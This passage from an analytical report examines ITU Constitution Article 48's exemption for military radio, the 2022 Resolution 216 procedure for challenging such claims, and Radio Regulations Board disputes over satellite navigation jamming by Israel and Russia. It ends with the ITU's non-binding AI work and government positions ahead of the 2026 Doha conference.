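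But secrecy does not justify withholding everything. Other countries can often track a large satellite that stays above the same point on the equator, so confirming that it exists may reveal little. A government could reasonably refuse to disclose the satellite's exact frequencies and capabilities, which are more sensitive, and still show that it was in place. Ito's suggested minimum standard of proof would therefore have worked for military satellites.

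A government can also keep its secrets by leaving a satellite out of the Master Register, though losing the protection of an entry is a serious drawback if troops depend on the satellite. Still, a state that wants an entry is asking other countries to plan around its satellite, so they can fairly expect to be told that it exists.

### Objections without data

States have also used Article 48 to withhold information about stations on the ground. After the 2019 conference, the Board received a complaint about one such case. A state had asked to coordinate ground-based frequencies, and another state objected, then invoked Article 48 to avoid giving the technical characteristics of the assignments it wanted to protect. In its 2022 account, the Board did not identify either state but said the lack of data made it impossible to deal with the potential interference.

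Suppose a state plans a microwave link near its border, and its neighbour objects that the link would disturb a military radar. If the engineers knew the radar's frequency and location, they might solve the problem by turning an antenna or changing channel. Without that information, they cannot check whether the objection is justified. The planning state can abandon the link, or build it and risk interfering with the radar. Withholding the details may also harm the neighbour's army, because the engineers need them to protect the radar.

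The complaint came with a request that the Board write a rule of procedure on Article 48. The Board declined for the time being, because the 2019 conference had already referred the clause to the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference.

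## What Resolution 216 changed in 2022

The Plenipotentiary Conference that received the question met in Bucharest from 26 September to 14 October 2022. It left Article 48 unchanged but adopted a resolution on how states invoke it, published as ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023). Unlike an amendment, a resolution needs no ratification, but it ranks below the Constitution and cannot remove a freedom the Constitution grants. Any state can still invoke Article 48 for a military radio installation, and Resolution 216 deals with the state's obligations to the ITU once it has done so.

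### What the Board asked for and what it got

In the paper that ITU published in July 2022, the Board asked the conference to confirm four points.

| The Board's request | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|
| A state that invokes Article 48 must use the assignment exclusively for military radio installations | The state undertakes to use it for military radio installations, without the word "exclusively" |
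| No state can invoke Article 48 for non-military or mixed use | The ordinary rules apply to an assignment in non-military use, and states should consider separate assignments |
| The Bureau and the Board can seek clarification and apply the ordinary rules if reliable information points to misuse | They can, but the state may withhold sensitive information and suspend the Board's decision by appealing |
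| Military assignments have a right to recognition and protection only if they are in the Master Register | The preamble recognises that these rights come from recording and depend on the Radio Regulations |

The conference conceded most on mixed use, where it only invited states "to consider using separate frequency assignments" for their military and non-military installations. The invitation is not binding, so a defence ministry whose transponder carries both army and broadcasting traffic does not have to split its filing.

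It is less clear whether the ministry can keep the exemption for that transponder. Under the resolution's second operative paragraph ("resolves 2"), all relevant provisions of the Radio Regulations apply to an assignment covered by an invocation if it "is used for non-military radio installations". The broadcaster's ground stations are non-military, so on a literal reading the whole transponder comes under the ordinary rules, which is nearly what the Board wanted. The ministry would answer that the conference was presented with the word "exclusively" and left it out.

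Agerpres' news report of the adoption, *ITU 2022/ Resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022), summarised the provision in a way that helps the ministry. Under that summary, the ordinary rules continue to apply to non-military installations, so military stations on the same frequency would stay exempt. The literal reading is stronger because the resolution applies the rules to the assignment, not to each installation. The literal reading also gives the invitation a purpose, since a state that separates the two uses keeps its exemption for the military part.

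The conference made the resolution cover more uses of Article 48 than the Board had requested. The Board had asked for the power to seek clarification about assignments already in the Master Register. The resolution applies whenever a state invokes Article 48 while using the procedures of the Radio Regulations, for satellites or for stations on the ground. This includes cases where a state invokes it when objecting to a neighbour's plans.

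### The negotiation

The Board sent its chairman, Alamri, and another member, Jeanty, to Bucharest. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 91st Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022), Jeanty later told the Board that the conference had included several provisions at the Board's request. She listed the Bureau's right to ask questions, the appeal and the right to withhold sensitive information. The Board's July paper had not mentioned appeals or withheld information, so those two provisions were presumably added during the negotiations.

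Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, thought the resolution contained "more or less what the Board had sought". His assessment is fair on the right to ask questions, which was the Board's most urgent need, but it overstates what the Board got on exclusive military use.

The delegates also discussed, but left out, a sentence making clear that invoking Article 48 for a recorded assignment does not exempt the assignment from continuing coordination obligations. According to the minutes, the conference thought this "should be obvious". A government that reads "entire freedom" broadly may disagree, and it can now point out that the conference considered the sentence and did not adopt it.

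The omission matters in the earlier example of a microwave link planned near a neighbour's military radar, because coordination obliges the objecting state to supply data. Resolution 216 lets the Bureau question whether the radar is really military. If it is, the resolution does not require the neighbour to disclose the radar's frequency, so it does not help the engineers planning the link.

### The procedure and its two dates

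A state must explicitly invoke Article 48 in its submission, as the Bureau had required since the 2015 conference. By doing so, it undertakes to use the assignment for military radio installations and to revoke the invocation when that use ends. After revoking it, the state must give the Bureau all relevant information. For a satellite, this includes when the assignment came into use, which the invocation had allowed the state to withhold.

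If the Bureau suspects misuse, it may ask the state for clarification, but it must explain why. This requirement protects governments from speculative enquiries, although the explanation also shows them how much the Bureau knows. If the state disagrees with the Bureau's assessment, the case goes to the Board with the state's reasons. The Board may then decide that all the relevant rules apply to the assignment. The state can appeal to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, and the Board's decision is suspended until that conference decides.

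The Board therefore now has a mandate to decide these cases, and an invocation no longer ends the correspondence.

States that had invoked Article 48 before 15 October 2022, the day after the Bucharest conference closed, had until 20 November 2023 to reconsider. The next World Radiocommunication Conference opened in Dubai that day. If the use of a frequency had changed and a state revoked its invocation in time, it did not necessarily have to provide any additional information.

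Suppose a government invoked Article 48 in 2017 for a satellite that its army stopped using in 2021. If the government revoked the invocation in June 2023, it could return the assignment to the ordinary rules without accounting for the two years since the army stopped using it. If it waited until June 2024, it had to provide all the relevant information, including the dates of use. A government that first invoked Article 48 in 2023 never had the easier option.

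This was close to an amnesty, though it applied only where the use had changed. A state whose satellite had never been military, or had never existed, could not honestly rely on it, but might have done so anyway because it could revoke its claim without giving evidence. That may have been acceptable as a way to get false claims withdrawn. Under the resolution, the Bureau can still open an ordinary enquiry into the same assignment later.

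The Bureau can probably still ask about invocations of Article 48 that states made before October 2022 and did not revoke. The resolution's dates appear only in its paragraphs on revocation, so its paragraphs on military use and clarification presumably cover older invocations too.

### Where the procedure can fail

Under resolves 10, a state that explains itself does not have to give the Bureau or the Board information on military assignments that "may cause prejudice" to its defence installations. "May" is a low threshold, and the resolution names nobody to judge whether the prejudice is real, so in practice the state decides. The protection covers only military assignments, but a state could use it to avoid proving that a disputed assignment is military.

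The Board does not have to accept a refusal as proof. The state must give the basis for its disagreement, and the Board can weigh an unsupported claim against tracking data or an operator's advertisements for commercial capacity. According to the preamble, states are "by default assumed to be acting with integrity", and the words "by default" imply that evidence can rebut the assumption. The procedure could work if the Board is willing to draw conclusions from silence, but a cautious Board could dismiss nearly every case for lack of proof.

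The Board might have found it easier to reconcile secrecy with the need for proof if it had a way to examine evidence in private. Jeanty told her colleagues that their working methods might need review because the resolution recognises the need to keep such information confidential. When the Board reviewed its list of planned rules in March 2023, none of the drafts it mentioned dealt with this issue.

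The resolution also sets no deadline for a reply. In an ordinary enquiry under No. 13.6, a state that ignores the Bureau can lose its entry. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 92nd Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2023) records such a case. The Bureau asked the Republic of Korea to identify the satellite behind a network called SNUGLITE and received no reply after two reminders, and the Board cancelled the assignments. Under Resolution 216, a case reaches the Board when the state disagrees with the Bureau's assessment, but the text does not say what happens if the state never replies.

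It is also unclear whether the Bureau can question a state that has no satellite at its orbital position. The Bureau can ask about "possible non-compliant use", but such a state is not using the frequency at all and could argue that it promised only to avoid non-military use. The Bureau has good grounds to reply that the state undertook to *use* the assignment for military installations, which it cannot do without an installation. The conference did not remove the doubt, though it could have done so by confirming that No. 13.6 enquiries continue after an invocation.

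### State A's empty position under the new rules

The earlier example of State A and State B, with every date moved forward by eight years, shows how the new procedure works. State A again has an entry but no satellite, and State B's filing now expires on 1 June 2028. In May 2026, B sends the Bureau launch records and tracking data. The Bureau writes to A on 1 June, and on 20 August A replies that Article 48 applies.

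Under the old practice the enquiry would end here, but now the Bureau writes again on 15 September, summarises B's evidence and asks A to clarify. On 15 January 2027, A answers that the assignments serve its armed forces and that naming the satellite would endanger them. The Bureau is not convinced and refers the case to the Board.

ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) give provisional dates for three Board meetings in 2027: in February, from 24 May to 1 June, and in September. If the Board rules against A on 1 June, A can appeal to the World Radiocommunication Conference later that year, and B will have an answer before its own filing expires.

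But if A does not reply until June 2027 and the Board uses its September meeting to ask for more detail, the ruling slips to 2028, after the conference. The next conference is not due until 2031, so A gains about four years by delaying its reply for five months. B's deadline passes in the meantime, so B must either launch beside an entry that may still be valid or give up its filing.

Even if the Board rules against A in 2031, A does not lose its entry at once, because the Board has decided only that the ordinary rules apply. The Bureau still has to ask A for evidence under No. 13.6, allow time for the reminders and then ask the Board to cancel the entry.

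A could also use those years to launch a satellite. A case outside Article 48 suggests this might save its entry. ITU's *WRC-23 decisions included in the Minutes of Plenary meetings* (2024) describes the Chinese network CHINASAT-D-163E. The Board had ordered the Bureau to remove the network's assignments for breaking the rules on bringing a satellite into use, but it postponed the removal for four frequency bands until the end of the 2023 conference.

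The conference found that the Board had acted correctly but let China keep those bands. By then a new satellite, CHINASAT 19, was operating at the position, and China had reached coordination agreements with several governments, including its closest neighbours in orbit, Japan and Australia. China's case was more sympathetic than A's, because it had reported its use on time and one of its satellites had malfunctioned. Even so, governments were reluctant to take frequencies from a working satellite.

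The Chinese case also shows how unusual the appeal in Resolution 216 is. In that case, the Board chose to postpone the removal for only some bands, whereas any appeal under Resolution 216, however weak, automatically suspends the whole decision.

### Which rules apply during an appeal

*ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the "Third Way"* (Franzoso, 2023) examines the legal position while a Board decision is in abeyance, including whether a party that carries on as before and then loses its appeal is responsible for breaking the rules during the appeal.

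Franzoso argues that Resolution 216 has the status of a treaty, and that ITU members consistently treat even non-binding decisions as binding because they need a common system to communicate. Franzoso concludes that this practice gives the Board's ruling legal force throughout the appeal. Franzoso rejects the alternative of applying the conference's decision retroactively, because neither the ITU's treaties nor general international law supports it.

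The argument has two weaknesses. Franzoso treats Resolution 216 as part of the Radio Regulations, but the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted it separately and the ITU published it among its basic texts. More seriously, if the Board's decision applies in full during the appeal, the words "in abeyance" have no effect.

Article 48 exempts only military installations, so a commercial station never had the exemption, whatever its government told the Bureau. The Board's decision establishes that the station had its duties from the start, and suspending that decision during an appeal only stops the Bureau from acting on it. A state that loses its appeal was therefore in breach all along, and the ruling does not have to be applied retroactively.

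The conclusion would come too late to help B much, because B would already have spent years designing around A's entry. There appears to be no published reply to Franzoso's article.

### The record since 2022

In November 2022 Vassiliev, who headed the Bureau's department for ground-based services, told the Board that some disputes had been on hold until the Bucharest conference, which passed the resolution. He said governments were insisting on guidance, and he named one dispute from Lithuania. ITU's website lists a Lithuanian submission among the documents for the Board's next meeting, in March 2023.

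It is hard to tell how much states and the Bureau have used the procedure, because the ITU does not appear to have published how many invocations states revoked before the November 2023 deadline or how many clarification requests the Bureau has sent since. Even if it had, low numbers could mean either that states had stopped misusing the clause or that the Bureau was reluctant to challenge them.

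The Secretary-General brought the resolution to the attention of the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference, as instructed. Jeanty and Maniewicz had both said the conference would not need to act on it. In April 2024 the Bureau circulated a list of decisions from the conference's minutes, and none of them concerns Article 48. The next conference that can hear an appeal is in 2027.

France and Greece kept negotiating over their neighbouring satellites, and by March 2023 they planned to complete a partial coordination agreement at their next meeting. The Board welcomed this and told the Bureau to keep helping, but did not mention Article 48 in its decision. Both governments have satellites in orbit, so an agreement on sharing frequencies is more useful to them than a ruling on which satellites are military.

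The Board's agenda for March 2026 lists no dispute under Article 48, though one could have come up under a more general item. It lists a request from Italy for more time to bring two networks, SICRAL-2A and SICRAL-3A, into use. Spain made a similar request for SECOMSAT-5-30W, a network for its military satellite system. Italy had saved part of another SICRAL filing in 2015 by invoking Article 48, but this time both governments evidently preferred to request an extension openly rather than rely on the article to excuse a missed deadline. The reason may be that the Bureau can now question an invocation, but an extension also gives a state firmer rights, as it did before 2022.

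The resolution also required the Secretary-General to report on its implementation to the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference, but no such report appears to be public. The conference opened in Doha on 9 November and was due to run until 27 November, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). The Board had chosen Hasanova and Beaumier, both members since before the Bucharest conference, to represent it in Doha.

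Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. Gibson also listed agreements on resilience, connectivity and space communications. As of early December 2026, the Bucharest text of Resolution 216 appears to be the latest published version.

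## Military jamming and the duty to avoid harmful interference

An army that jams satellite navigation does not need an entry in the Master Register, so the enquiries that can expose a false satellite filing are of little use against it. A neighbouring state has to rely on the duty to prevent harmful interference, which No. 203 applies to military stations "so far as possible". Since 2024 the Board has handled complaints that transmissions from Israel and Russia were interfering with satellite navigation. Israel accepted limits on its transmissions in 2025, but the interference from Russia had grown worse by March 2026.

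### Why jamming crosses borders

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites roughly 20,000 km above the Earth. The signals arrive very faint. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 100 km from the receiver delivers 40,000 times as much power as an identical one 20,000 km away. A modest transmitter on the ground can therefore drown out the satellite signals.

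*Resolution 676 (WRC-23)*, a presentation by an Airbus specialist (Azoulaï, 2026), distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming signals stop a receiver from finding and following the satellites. Spoofing signals, unlike jamming signals, imitate the satellites, so the receiver may track the false signals alongside the real ones or instead of them. Pilots usually notice when jamming disables a receiver, but a spoofed receiver can show a plausible but wrong position.

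Armed forces use both methods against drones and missiles that steer by satellite. They cannot confine the effect to enemy weapons, because civilian receivers nearby use the same frequency bands. The signal also crosses borders. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a line of sight to transmitters on the ground up to about 400 km away. A jammer in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, could therefore affect an aircraft over Vilnius, some 300 km to the east, even if the curve of the Earth blocked the signal from reaching cars in the city.

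Under the Constitution's definition, such interference is harmful as soon as it endangers a navigation service, so a state can complain before an accident happens. Ships depend on the same signals, and thousands sail through the Baltic each year, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* by IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids. Some telecommunications networks also need the satellites for precise timing.

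### The scale of the problem

In July 2022, the Bureau warned governments about interference with satellite navigation in Circular Letter CR/488, ITU's *Prevention of harmful interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service Receivers* (2022). A large aircraft manufacturer had monitored airliners' receivers in flight and detected 10,843 interference events worldwide in 2021, most of them in the Middle East. Passenger, cargo and humanitarian flights had lost some or all of their satellite navigation.

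ITU's *Minutes of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) give a more recent figure. In November 2025 the ITU's Secretary-General told the Board that reports of jamming and spoofing had risen by 14 per cent in the first ten months of the year, compared with the same months of 2024. This figure counts government reports, so it measures something different from the manufacturer's count. One report can cover months of jamming, and a government that expects no result may stop reporting.

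In March 2022, before the current disputes, the Board asked governments to ensure that their operators complied with several provisions. These included Article 48, which the letter CR/488 quotes in full next to Article 45. The Board evidently saw Article 48 as a source of duties for armed forces as well as an exemption.

The letter also cites No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations, which forbids unnecessary transmissions, superfluous signals and "false or misleading signals". A defence ministry can argue that jamming an incoming drone is necessary, but that argument does not work for spoofing, because the rule forbids misleading signals whether or not they serve a purpose. To justify spoofing, the ministry would have to rely on "so far as possible" in No. 203 and show that it had no workable alternative.

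### Resolution 676 and the "right" to deny access

The World Radiocommunication Conference addressed the problem in ITU's *Resolution 676 (WRC-23)* (2023). The resolution urges governments to act against unauthorised transmitters that could disturb satellite navigation, and to report interference when they see fit. It also urges them to encourage cooperation among radio regulators, aviation and maritime bodies, and security authorities, including on risks that the security authorities create.

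Governments should act on this request for cooperation "without prejudice to the right of administrations to deny access" to satellite navigation "for security or defence purposes".

Two months later, Mettrop (2024) objected to the resolution in *Resolution COM5/5 (WRC-23)*, a working paper titled with the resolution's provisional number. The paper went to the spectrum panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, but was not an agreed ICAO position. Mettrop argued that the resolution gave the first global recognition to a right to deny access. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Ministry of Defence have a written agreement on when the military may hold jamming trials and how much notice it must give. Mettrop feared that the new wording would weaken the aviation authority's bargaining position in such arrangements, and that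 other countries might not have similar safeguards.

Azoulaï quotes a different account from another ICAO panel, which said that states would not have agreed to the resolution without a reference to their right to interfere with radio services for security purposes. According to the panel, the phrase only restated a right that had existed at the ITU since the 1950s.

The panel is probably right about the negotiations, but it overstates what Article 48 permits. At most, the article excuses interference that a military station cannot avoid.

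The words "without prejudice" also preserve whatever right a state already has and do not create a new one. A World Radiocommunication Conference could not have created one anyway, because its decisions must conform to the Constitution. This matters most for security services outside the armed forces, because Article 48 covers only military installations. A police or intelligence agency whose jammer disturbs flights in a neighbouring country therefore has no exemption to preserve, although Mettrop pointed out that the phrase seems to give such services a right they arguably lacked.

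Mettrop's concern about domestic politics is harder to dismiss. A general who wants to hold a jamming exercise can now show the aviation regulator a UN text that mentions a right to deny access, and few people involved will know that the phrase adds little in law.

The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation systems, also criticized the conference in *ITU* (2024) for not limiting the right to a state's own territory. The foundation acknowledged that a lawyer might consider that limit implicit. There is a good case for that reading, because the resolution's preamble quotes the duty in Article 45 not to interfere with other countries' services. But the foundation is right that an explicit limit would have been clearer, especially for governments already jamming across borders.

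In 2024 the Board told governments to read this phrase of the resolution in the context of Articles 45, 47 and 48 of the Constitution, according to *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*, ITU's public web page of Board decisions on the subject. Article 47 obliges states to prevent false distress, safety and identification signals. On that reading, a government can't treat the resolution as a separate licence to jam. The Board did not explain how the strict duty in Article 45 fits with the qualified one in Article 48, which is the point a government would dispute.

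### Israel's fifteen-minute limit

Jordan complained to the Board in 2024 about interference to satellite navigation from sources west of its borders. Israel said it was willing to cooperate and investigate. Jordan also wanted the Board to publicise the case under Resolution 119 of the Plenipotentiary Conference, which allows the Board to do so at a state's request. The Board thought this premature because the governments were still going to take further action.

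By the Board's next meeting, in March 2025, Egypt had complained too. Israel replied that it had found no source on its territory that matched the complaints. The Board urged Israel to stop any interference that affected safety services and told the Bureau to arrange talks.

The talks took place at the ITU's headquarters on 10 July 2025. According to the ITU's *Minutes of the 99th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025), Israel by then no longer ruled out that it was causing interference, and it promised to investigate and look for solutions.

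Israel then committed to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical national infrastructure, and for no longer than fifteen minutes. In November it told the Board what it had done. There had been no complaints since July, and the Board considered the cases resolved.

The lack of complaints is better evidence of improvement than Israel's own report, because Jordan and Egypt had complained before and could easily have done so again. But it does not show that the talks caused the improvement. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 had ended about two weeks before the talks, so Israel may have had less reason to jam. The commitment sets no daily limit on transmissions, and nobody outside Israel checks whether a threat was imminent. Still, the Board's agenda for March 2026 lists no new complaint from either neighbour.

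None of the Board's published decisions on the dispute mentions an Israeli claim under Article 48. Israel justified its transmissions by citing the threats it faced. But its limits on those transmissions resemble what No. 203 would require of a military station, since they confine the interference to cases where the armed forces can least avoid it.

The Board accepted this compromise but did not make it a rule. At the same meeting it urged all governments to prevent any transmission that could harm other countries' navigation receivers. That standard would rule out fifteen minutes of jamming, but in practice the Board accepted much less from Israel.

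### Russia and the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania brought a similar complaint against Russia to the March 2025 meeting. Measurements had traced the interference to Russian territory. The Board urged Russia to stop any interference that affected safety services and said that jamming and spoofing directly contravened No. 15.1.

By July, Finland had joined the complaint, and the interference had spread to receivers on the ground well inland. Finland and Lithuania also reported interference to mobile phone networks. Russia had either acknowledged their reports without acting or not replied.

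Russia admitted more in its answer to the Board than Israel had. It said that for three years its enemies had used satellite navigation to guide munitions at military and civilian targets in Russia, including in regions that border the Baltic states. It called operating equipment that might cause the interference "a forced measure" to protect nuclear power stations, transport and other vital facilities, and said this could end only when the threats did. Russia added that it was doing everything possible to limit the effect on civilian receivers.

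Board members disagreed about how to respond. Cheng wanted to urge the governments to work together and take all possible measures to reduce the effect on receivers. Beaumier called Russia's reasoning unacceptable. The Board's decision was closer to Beaumier's view. It found that Russia had deliberately caused the interference to protect its infrastructure. It also declared that two countries at war still have duties to other states under the ITU's treaties, and that the war does not justify endangering lives and critical infrastructure in countries outside it.

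This is the Board's clearest statement on jamming in wartime, but it concerns harm to states outside a conflict, so it does not settle what Russia and Ukraine owe each other. It also does not mention Article 48 or the words "so far as possible". If the Board meant that war can never excuse harm to a neutral neighbour, those words would have little effect when armed forces need them most. The statement is easier to reconcile with the Constitution if it means that war alone does not excuse the interference, and that a state still has to show it could not have avoided it.

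### Did Russia invoke Article 48?

Russia cited Article 48 on 12 March 2026, at an online meeting with Lithuania that the Bureau attended. According to the Bureau's account in ITU's March 2026 minutes, Russia denied deliberately trying to disrupt its neighbours' services. It said the interference might come from military installations operating for national defence under Article 48, despite its efforts to limit their effect. Lithuania, which had located the source in the Kaliningrad region, replied that No. 203 still obliged those installations to prevent harmful interference.

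Russia explicitly appealed to Article 48, but it did so in conversation with another government and said only that military stations "might" be responsible. The minutes do not record Russia formally invoking the article in a submission to the Board. In July 2025, Russia had argued only on security grounds.

Formally invoking Article 48 would have made little difference. Resolution 216 lets the Bureau ask whether a state is really using a frequency for military purposes, and nobody doubts that Russia's jammers are military. The Baltic states need someone to decide whether Russia could have done more to avoid the interference, but Resolution 216 has no procedure for that.

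On the available evidence, Russia probably could have done more to avoid harmful interference. Israel also faced air attacks, and it accepted a limit on the length of each transmission. The Baltic states reported daily interference from Russia. Russia might answer that it faces more frequent attacks, but that would justify more frequent transmissions, not necessarily longer or stronger ones. The explanation Russia has given also concerns weapons that use satellite navigation, so it does not by itself account for the interference to mobile phone networks.

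Russia told Lithuania that a separate authority decided how strong the signals were and how long they lasted, and that its ministries would need three to six months to discuss improvements. The Constitution binds the state as a whole, so an internal division of powers does not excuse a state from its obligations. The talks produced so little because the radio officials who attended could not order the armed forces to weaken the signals.

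Two weeks later the Board again strongly urged Russia to comply with Articles 45 and 47 and to resolve the interference to safety services immediately. It did not respond to Russia's claim under Article 48 or to Lithuania's reply. The Board missed an opportunity, because for once two governments had set out opposing readings of Article 48 in a real dispute. Even a short statement that No. 203 required Russia to show what it had tried to do to prevent the interference would have given other states something to press for.

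The three months Russia had mentioned as a minimum ended in mid-June. A document list from ITU (2026) shows that the Bureau submitted another report on interference to satellite navigation for the Board's meeting at the end of that month.

### Satellites that serve Ukraine

Russia has faced separate complaints about the jamming of communications satellites. In this kind of jamming, a transmitter on the ground points at the satellite and overwhelms the signal it is supposed to relay, so one transmitter can disrupt a service for users across a continent.

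Sweden reported repeated interference to the satellite ASTRA-4A from March 2024. The disruption worsened in December, with interruptions of up to ten hours. Sweden traced the signals to Russia and Crimea, and the Leeheim monitoring station confirmed the locations. The Board named two of these locations, Pionersky in the Kaliningrad region and Sevastopol. Sweden concluded that the interference was intentional, because whoever was responsible had considerable engineering skill and could block entire transponders. The signals had weakened but not stopped by March 2025.

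France complained about interference to Eutelsat's satellites, and Luxembourg about interference to its own services. In May 2025 the Bureau also received unusually many reports of interference from Russian territory to American satellites.

Russia told the Board in July 2025 that the interference to the French, Swedish and Luxembourg services might come from military radio equipment. It objected that the three countries' civilian satellites were apparently serving the military interests of a third state, and it saw no point in further meetings until other UN bodies had dealt with that issue. De Selding's *Russia to international regulators* reported that Russia thought European countries had forfeited the right to protest if their satellites supported Ukraine's armed forces. The minutes show that Russia called the use of the satellites unacceptable and set a condition for talks, but they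 do not show it saying that the satellites had lost all protection.

France replied that its networks complied with the Radio Regulations and had a right to international protection. It said that the interference had affected civilian services and that Russia had produced no evidence from its promised investigation. Russia had also relied on a rule that reserves part of the 14 GHz range for countries outside Europe to send programmes up to broadcasting satellites. Board member Mannepalli considered the rule irrelevant because the complaints concerned a different service.

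The Board rejected Russia's condition, saying that states could not make compliance with the ITU's treaties depend on settling a dispute outside the ITU. It urged Russia to stop any deliberate interference and to keep investigating.

The broader claim that de Selding reported would also fail under ITU law. Article 45 protects radio services that follow the Radio Regulations, and it makes no exception for services with military customers. If it did, most large commercial satellites could lose protection, since armed forces rent capacity on many of them. A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs whether a satellite that helps an army is a lawful target in war. The Board has no mandate to decide that question, and Beaumier said the same about the peaceful use of civilian satellites.

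At the same meeting, the Board granted a request from France and Sweden to publish information about the case under Resolution 119. In March it had considered publication premature. By November, the Bureau was reporting on meetings between Russia, France and Sweden, so Russia had evidently stopped refusing to talk, at least to those two countries.

The decision to publish may have helped, but Russia had another reason to return. It had brought a complaint about interference to its satellites to the November meeting, and Ukraine had replied. Russia could hardly expect the Board's help with this complaint while it refused to discuss those of other states.

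### What the Board achieved without sanctions

Evidence of where the interference came from has been the most useful tool. A jammer has to transmit, so neighbouring states can locate it from outside the country. Investigators of AI harms would often lack this advantage. In both the satellite case and the Baltic case, Russia did not dispute where the signals came from, so it had to justify the interference, and its answers gave the Board admissions it could use.

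The United Kingdom and China disagree about the source of interference to BBC shortwave broadcasts. Britain says it comes from China and has submitted data to support this. China used several monitoring stations to find the direction of signals on the same frequencies and detected only the BBC's own transmitters. In March 2026 Britain saw no basis for more talks until China acknowledged the source. Without agreement on the source, the Board could only ask both sides to exchange more information, because either set of measurements might have missed an intermittent signal.

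But locating the source of interference does not by itself stop a government that wants to keep transmitting. In early 2026 France traced interference with one of its satellites to Iraq, where somebody was using unused capacity on the satellite to relay their own signals. Iraq did not answer France's reports, but it acted, and the interference ended on 27 February, before the Board had discussed the case. Iraq had no reason to protect a pirate operator, whereas Russia considers its jammers essential to its defence, so similar evidence has had much less effect on Russia.

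Mediation has a mixed record. The Bureau's talks with Israel, Jordan and Egypt were followed by a specific commitment, and the complaints stopped. Its meeting with Russia and Lithuania produced an explanation and a timetable for discussions inside the Russian government. Cheng suggested that the Bureau write to a higher authority in Russia. Such a letter might have reached the people who control the transmitters. Two other members agreed, but the Board's decision did not include the suggestion.

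The case for publicity is even weaker. Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, said ITU members had wanted persistent interference to have consequences, and Beaumier hoped a public web page would pressure the governments responsible. The page on satellite navigation was online by November 2025. In March 2026 the Baltic states reported that the interference had become wider, stronger and more persistent, and that spoofing made up half of it in some areas.

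Publicity works best against a government that would be embarrassed to be seen causing interference, but Russia had already defended its jamming openly. The Baltic states may also have doubted the value of publicity. When Board member Azzouz proposed publishing their case under Resolution 119, Mannepalli pointed out that none of them had requested it.

The Board has no stronger measure available. Removing an entry from the Master Register has no effect on a jammer that never had one. In a separate dispute over unauthorised Starlink terminals in Iran, Board member Fianko said in March 2026 that the Board had exhausted its tools and could not enforce its decisions. Maniewicz replied that it still had to keep pointing out breaches until governments resolved them. Pointing out breaches has some value for a state that wants to show it never accepted the interference, but it does not protect that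 state's aircraft.

The 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference could make the duty more precise when it reviews the resolutions of earlier conferences. Azoulaï called on states to observe strict limits and conditions when they cause such interference, and Israel's commitment offers a model. A revised Resolution 676 could urge governments to jam only against imminent threats, for a fixed time and with warnings to nearby air traffic controllers. The revision would not change Article 48, and states could still ignore it, but it would give the Board a common standard for judging whether a military station had done what was possible. A government that exceeded the limits would have to explain why.

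## Whether Article 48 itself would reach AI

Article 48 applies to Russia's jammers because they are military radio installations, even if it excuses little of what they do. But much defence AI does not use radio. An army can train a model in a data centre, reach it by cable and use it to sort intelligence reports. If governments ever adopted binding AI rules through the ITU, Article 48 as it stands would not exempt that model. It could exempt AI that runs a military radar or radio link, though some duties would still apply.

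### What the ITU does on AI now

The ITU's AI work consists of standards, training and meetings, none of which bind governments. Much of the current programme dates from the 2022 Bucharest conference, which adopted both Resolution 214 on AI and telecommunications and the resolution on Article 48. ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026) lists AI among the major lines of work that the conference started.

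By early 2026 the ITU had more than 470 AI standards and related publications, counting those still in development, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Many are about running networks, such as using machine learning to balance traffic or predict call quality. Others are closer to AI policy. One study group is working on the security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), including how to verify an agent's identity. Another has begun work on "embodied AI", which controls physical machines such as robots.

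The ITU also runs a course on AI governance in which officials draft five-year plans for their own countries. Its AI for Good summit, held with another UN forum in July 2026, drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The ITU, UNESCO and a UN technology office together provide the secretariat for two bodies that the UN General Assembly created, the International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU staff organise consultations and meetings for both, which gives the ITU influence over the discussion but no power to regulate.

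### What governments wanted from Doha

No government appears to have asked the Doha conference of November 2026 to give the ITU binding powers over AI. Governments and regional groups submitted six proposals to revise Resolution 214. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by Anthony Rutkowski, describes five of them as modest. These five came from Australia, from the African, Arab and European regional groups, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

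The United States submitted the other proposal, which would have prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution. In 2022 the United States had helped propose Resolution 214, along with Canada and European governments. Its position had hardened well before Doha. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said his country "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as reported in Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

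The European Union's objection was narrower. In *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), ministers in the Council of the European Union supported the ITU's work on AI "within its mandate", such as the AI for Good summits. They opposed reopening the International Telecommunication Regulations, one of the treaties through which the ITU could make binding AI rules.

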